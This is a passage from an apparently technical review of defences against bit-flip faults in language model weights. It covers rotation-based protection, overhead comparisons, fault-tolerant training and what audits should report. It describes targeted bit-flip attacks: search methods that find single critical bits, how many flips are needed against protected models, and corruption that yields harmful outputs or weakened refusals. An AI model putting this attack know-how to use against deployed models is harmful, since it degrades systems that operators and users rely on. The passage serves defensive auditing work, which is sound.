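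The results for random faults are less conclusive. No rotated model failed in 1,000 trials, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% ($3/n$ for $n$ trials without a failure). Unprotected Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials, so rotation clearly helped that model. Unprotected Llama-2-7B failed in only 0.1% of trials, too rarely for the test to show an improvement.

An attacker who knows the rotation would need between 1,906 and 12,197 bit flips to recreate one of the three original single-bit failures. Liu and Chen note that this is not a lower limit for attacks in general, since an attacker could aim for a different failure that needs fewer flips.

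The table shows how much time the methods add when running Qwen2.5-7B on an Nvidia H200 chip. QuaRot is an existing rotation method for compressing models, and FaR spreads the work of important connections over other connections.

| Method | Storage | Time to process a prompt | Time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR checksums | 0.05% | 4.4% | 123% |
| FaR | 1.4% | 434% | 118% |
| QuaRot | 0.02% | 22.7% | 5.6% |
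| Rotated Robustness | 0.10% | 6.1% | 4.8% |

Liu and Chen wrote their own versions of RADAR and FaR for this chip, so better software might reduce those overheads. On the five largest models, QuaRot resisted the targeted search about as well as Liu and Chen's method. An operator who uses a rotation like QuaRot's to compress a model may therefore already have much of this protection.

The method protects only the eight-bit weights of the attention and feed-forward matrices, not the gains, embeddings, step sizes or its own stored rotation data. Gains are a particular problem because scaling each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then scaling. Storing a second copy of the gains and step sizes would protect both, and would take about 6 MB for Llama 3.1 8B.

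### Training a model to expect faults

Developers can also train a model on simulated faults so that it learns to work around them. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) did this with thousands of small Llama-style models, the largest with 930 million weights. They aim to run models on chips that save energy by working at voltages too low for perfect reliability.

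During training, they divided the numbers entering each attention and feed-forward multiplication into groups of four and set each group to zero with a probability $p$ of up to 0.2. The zeroed groups changed with every text, so a model could not learn to avoid particular faulty places. They kept normalisation, embeddings and the output matrix free of faults.

They measured the cost of the faults by comparing each model with an ordinary one. Let $L(p, N, D)$ be the loss of a model with $N$ weights, trained on $D$ tokens and used at fault rate $p$. They find the size $\eta$ of a fault-free model that does equally well:

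$$L(0, \eta, D) = L(p, N, D)$$

The ratio $\eta/N$ is the share of the model that does useful work despite the faults. As models grew, this share fell at first, then began to rise beyond a certain size. McCourt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn an efficient form of error correction, but they infer this from the trend and have not found an error-correcting code inside a model. They estimate that a test at around 100 billion weights would take as much computing power as a very large commercial training run.

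Models trained without faults did badly when faults appeared later. At high fault rates, more training data could make them worse. Training with faults avoided this collapse but needed more data to reach the same loss, and the extra amount grew with the fault rate.

These results do not yet show that such models could withstand flipped bits in stored weights. McCourt and colleagues assume that the hardware detects each error and replaces the affected products with zeros, so the model loses a normal contribution but never receives a huge wrong value. In their design, only the matrix multiplications run on unreliable hardware. These account for over 99% of the arithmetic in large models, so running everything else on reliable hardware would add little overhead, but the experiments do not show what would happen if normalisation or the embeddings were faulty too.

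### What an audit should state

Someone deciding how to protect a model needs more than a ranking of its components. The table lists what an audit should report and what Khalil and Hoque provide for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Item | What Khalil and Hoque report |
|---|---|
| Type of fault | Top-bit flips in stored weights, chosen by a search |
| Number format | Eight-bit integers, with the format of the gains unclear |
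| What the comparison holds equal | 0.1% of each layer's weights, with "layer" undefined |
| Average damage for each component | Random flips in the selected layer only |
| Worst damage found for each component | The best set of flips in the selected layer only |
| Tasks | MMLU and MMLU-Pro |

The audit should report the average and the worst case separately, because a component can withstand millions of random faults and still contain one bit that ruins the model when flipped. For the average, it should give the number of trials and the failure rate they can rule out. It should also count the faults in each component, because a test that almost never hits a normalisation gain will make gains look safe.

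Auditors cannot prove that a search has found the worst case, so they should report which search methods they used, how long they ran them and which weights the searches could not change. The comparison of five searches on Llama-2-7B showed that using several methods is better than using one. If the operator adds protection, the auditors should search again with full knowledge of it, and allow flips in every part of memory that a real attacker could reach, including checksums, step sizes and rotation data.

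The choice of tasks can change the ranking. An audit that used only multiple-choice questions would have missed the harmful outputs that Yan and colleagues found most often after attention flips. Perplexity, longer written answers and refusal tests would each reveal damage that MMLU can miss.

An audit also holds only for the stored file that was tested. Converting a model from 16 to 8 bits, folding its gains into the matrices or rotating its weights leaves its answers almost unchanged but can completely change which bits are critical. Fine-tuning seems to leave critical weights in place, so auditors of a fine-tuned model should first test the positions known to be critical in the public base model.
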